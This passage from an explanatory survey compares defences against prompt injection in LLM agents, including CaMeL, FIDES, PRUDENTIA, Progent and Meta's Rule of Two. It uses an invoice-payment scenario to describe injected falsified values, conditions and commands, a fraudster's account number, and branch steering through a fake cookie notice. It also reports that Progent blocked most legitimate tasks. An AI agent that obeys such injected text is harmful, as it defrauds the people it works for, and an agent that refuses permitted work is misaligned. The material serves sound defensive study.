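| A condition | Pay if the goods have arrived, otherwise wait | The text falsely reports a delivery |
| A calculation | Accept the lowest of three quotes | The text distorts the comparison |
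| The instructions themselves | Follow the payment terms on the invoice | The terms include an extra command |

The survey tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini, but not CaMeL or FIDES. The better defences nearly stopped attacks on the choice of tool and on delegated instructions. They did little against false values, false conditions and distorted calculations, where the agent calls a permitted tool for a bad reason. Progent, which checks tool calls against written rules, protected the choice of tool best. But with Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks even when there was no attack, and it ran faster than the unprotected agent because so many tasks were refused early.

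Costa and colleagues give a more exact definition, calling a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contain. By their count, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent, including 7 of the 16 banking tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks these tasks by design because the file could also contain malicious instructions.

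A program with branches can handle some cases where later steps depend on earlier results. The CaMeL program for the invoices handles any number of messages and both outcomes of the comparison, although its author hasn't seen any invoices. Such programs grow quickly when less is predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a cookie notice or an open window can change what the next click should be. The plans contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

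Attackers can also exploit the branches in a plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan contained a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and reached the attacker's site without departing from its plan. They call this branch steering. Their setup used no policies on values, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. They tried two other checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but attacks exist against both. A payment tool is easier to protect, since its arguments have names and the program can compare the account number with a record.

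Researchers have three main replies to the objection. One is to allow replanning but restrict what the agent may do afterwards. In FIDES, for example, the planner may open an invoice and revise its plan, but then can't make a payment without approval. This restriction doesn't interfere with the task if the planner opens the invoice only to answer a question from the clerk. In one run by Kolluri and colleagues, PRUDENTIA opened untrusted calendar entries and an email without requesting approval, because it had determined that the rest of the task required no sensitive tool.

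Another design limits the form of what the planner reads. The quarantined model answers "yes" or "no", or chooses from a fixed list, and the program enforces that format. FIDES can include the format in the label, so a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email while rejecting free text from the same email. A single "yes" can't carry an instruction to contact the attacker's server. But a short answer can still do harm. If the planner asks whether the accounts department has confirmed the new account, one false "yes" is enough for the fraud to succeed. Restricting the format to digits doesn't help either, because the fraudster's account number consists of digits.

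CaMeL's planner also needs the formats of the tools' results, because it must write code to handle results it will never see. An ordinary agent can work out a result's structure by reading it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that the tool descriptions in AgentDojo and a second benchmark lacked these formats. The researchers added them by hand, which a developer has to do once for each set of tools.

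### When a person has to decide

The remaining option is to ask the user. PRUDENTIA's planning model can ask the user to endorse a text before opening it, or it can open the text and let the program request approval for each later call that needs it. The model chooses between these, but it can't skip a required approval, because the program uses the labels to decide when approval is required.

Approval requests protect the company only if the clerk reads them. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on approval fatigue, in which people who see frequent security prompts start to accept them without thinking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Neither group measured this for agents, so the approval counts don't show how many attacks a real clerk would stop. Reducing the requests from 52 to 7.3 gives the clerk more time for each, but the clerk may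 not read them any more carefully.

The policy determines how many requests the clerk must review. In a month with forty invoices, a rule that refuses every untrusted account number produces forty requests, nearly all of them for honest suppliers. If the program instead compares each number with the supplier's record and asks only when they differ, the clerk may get one or two. The request should show both numbers and where each came from. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying labels and origins this way but leave the screen design to future work.

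### Patterns for developers and current products

A developer who doesn't want to build a system like CaMeL can use parts of these designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list six patterns.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the values in those calls |
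| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | Change the values |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values and choose between planned branches |
| Context minimisation | The program removes text, such as the user's prompt, once it is no longer needed | Influence the steps before the removal |

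"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" applies its patterns to ten kinds of application. A customer-service chatbot can use the action selector because it needs only a few fixed replies. For an email assistant, the paper suggests plan-then-execute, dividing the work between two models, or having a model write a program that does the task. For a software engineering agent, it recommends only the division into two models, because the agent has to read and act on so much outside text.

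Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, is a quick test of when such measures are necessary. It lists three abilities: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent should have at most two of these in one session unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check is in place. The invoice assistant has all three. The company could use one session to read invoices and write restricted fields to a table, and another to draft payments from the table. Following the rule doesn't verify the values in the table, so the false account number would pass through unless the second session checked it against the supplier's record.

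According to Kolluri and colleagues, Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent, like GitHub Copilot, rely on a person to confirm consequential actions. These products use various rules of thumb to decide when to ask, but without labels they can't detect whether a stranger's text influenced an action, so they may ask about a harmless command and let a dangerous one through. Developers combine confirmations with the trained models and filters described earlier, and coding agents such as Claude Code also use sub-agents. A sub-agent's separate context keeps the main conversation shorter, but it works as a security boundary only if the program restricts the report the sub-agent sends back.

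### Designs against the missing properties

Even the strongest designs, CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA, depend on the user, the planner and the tools being trustworthy, so their guarantees don't cover the malicious helper tools studied by Li and colleagues. The designs also do little to prevent wasted work. Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 defences and found none that protects availability. Kolluri and colleagues saw agents in failed runs repeatedly try calls that the policy had already refused.

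The ratings in the table assume correct labels and suitable policies.

| Property | Fixed plan | Two models | CaMeL | FIDES and PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated source | No | Partly: the program keeps outside text apart | Yes: every value has a source tag | Yes: every value has a label |
| Separation of instructions from data | For the choice of tools | For the planner | For the planner | For the planner, until it opens a variable |
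| Non-interference | For the order of tools | No: values can change | No: values can change and select planned branches | No: policies limit the influence |
| Agreement of plan and execution | Yes | Not required | Yes: the interpreter runs the program as written | Not required |
| Least privilege and complete mediation | Partly: only planned tools work | Partly: the quarantined model has no tools | Yes: a policy checks each call | Mostly: a policy checks each call, but all tools stay available |
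| Guaranteed termination | Yes, for a finite list | Needs a step limit | For the program itself, which has no open-ended loops | Needs a step limit |
| Recovery | No | No | Partly: the record of data flow shows which values came from an invoice | Partly, if the labels name the writer |
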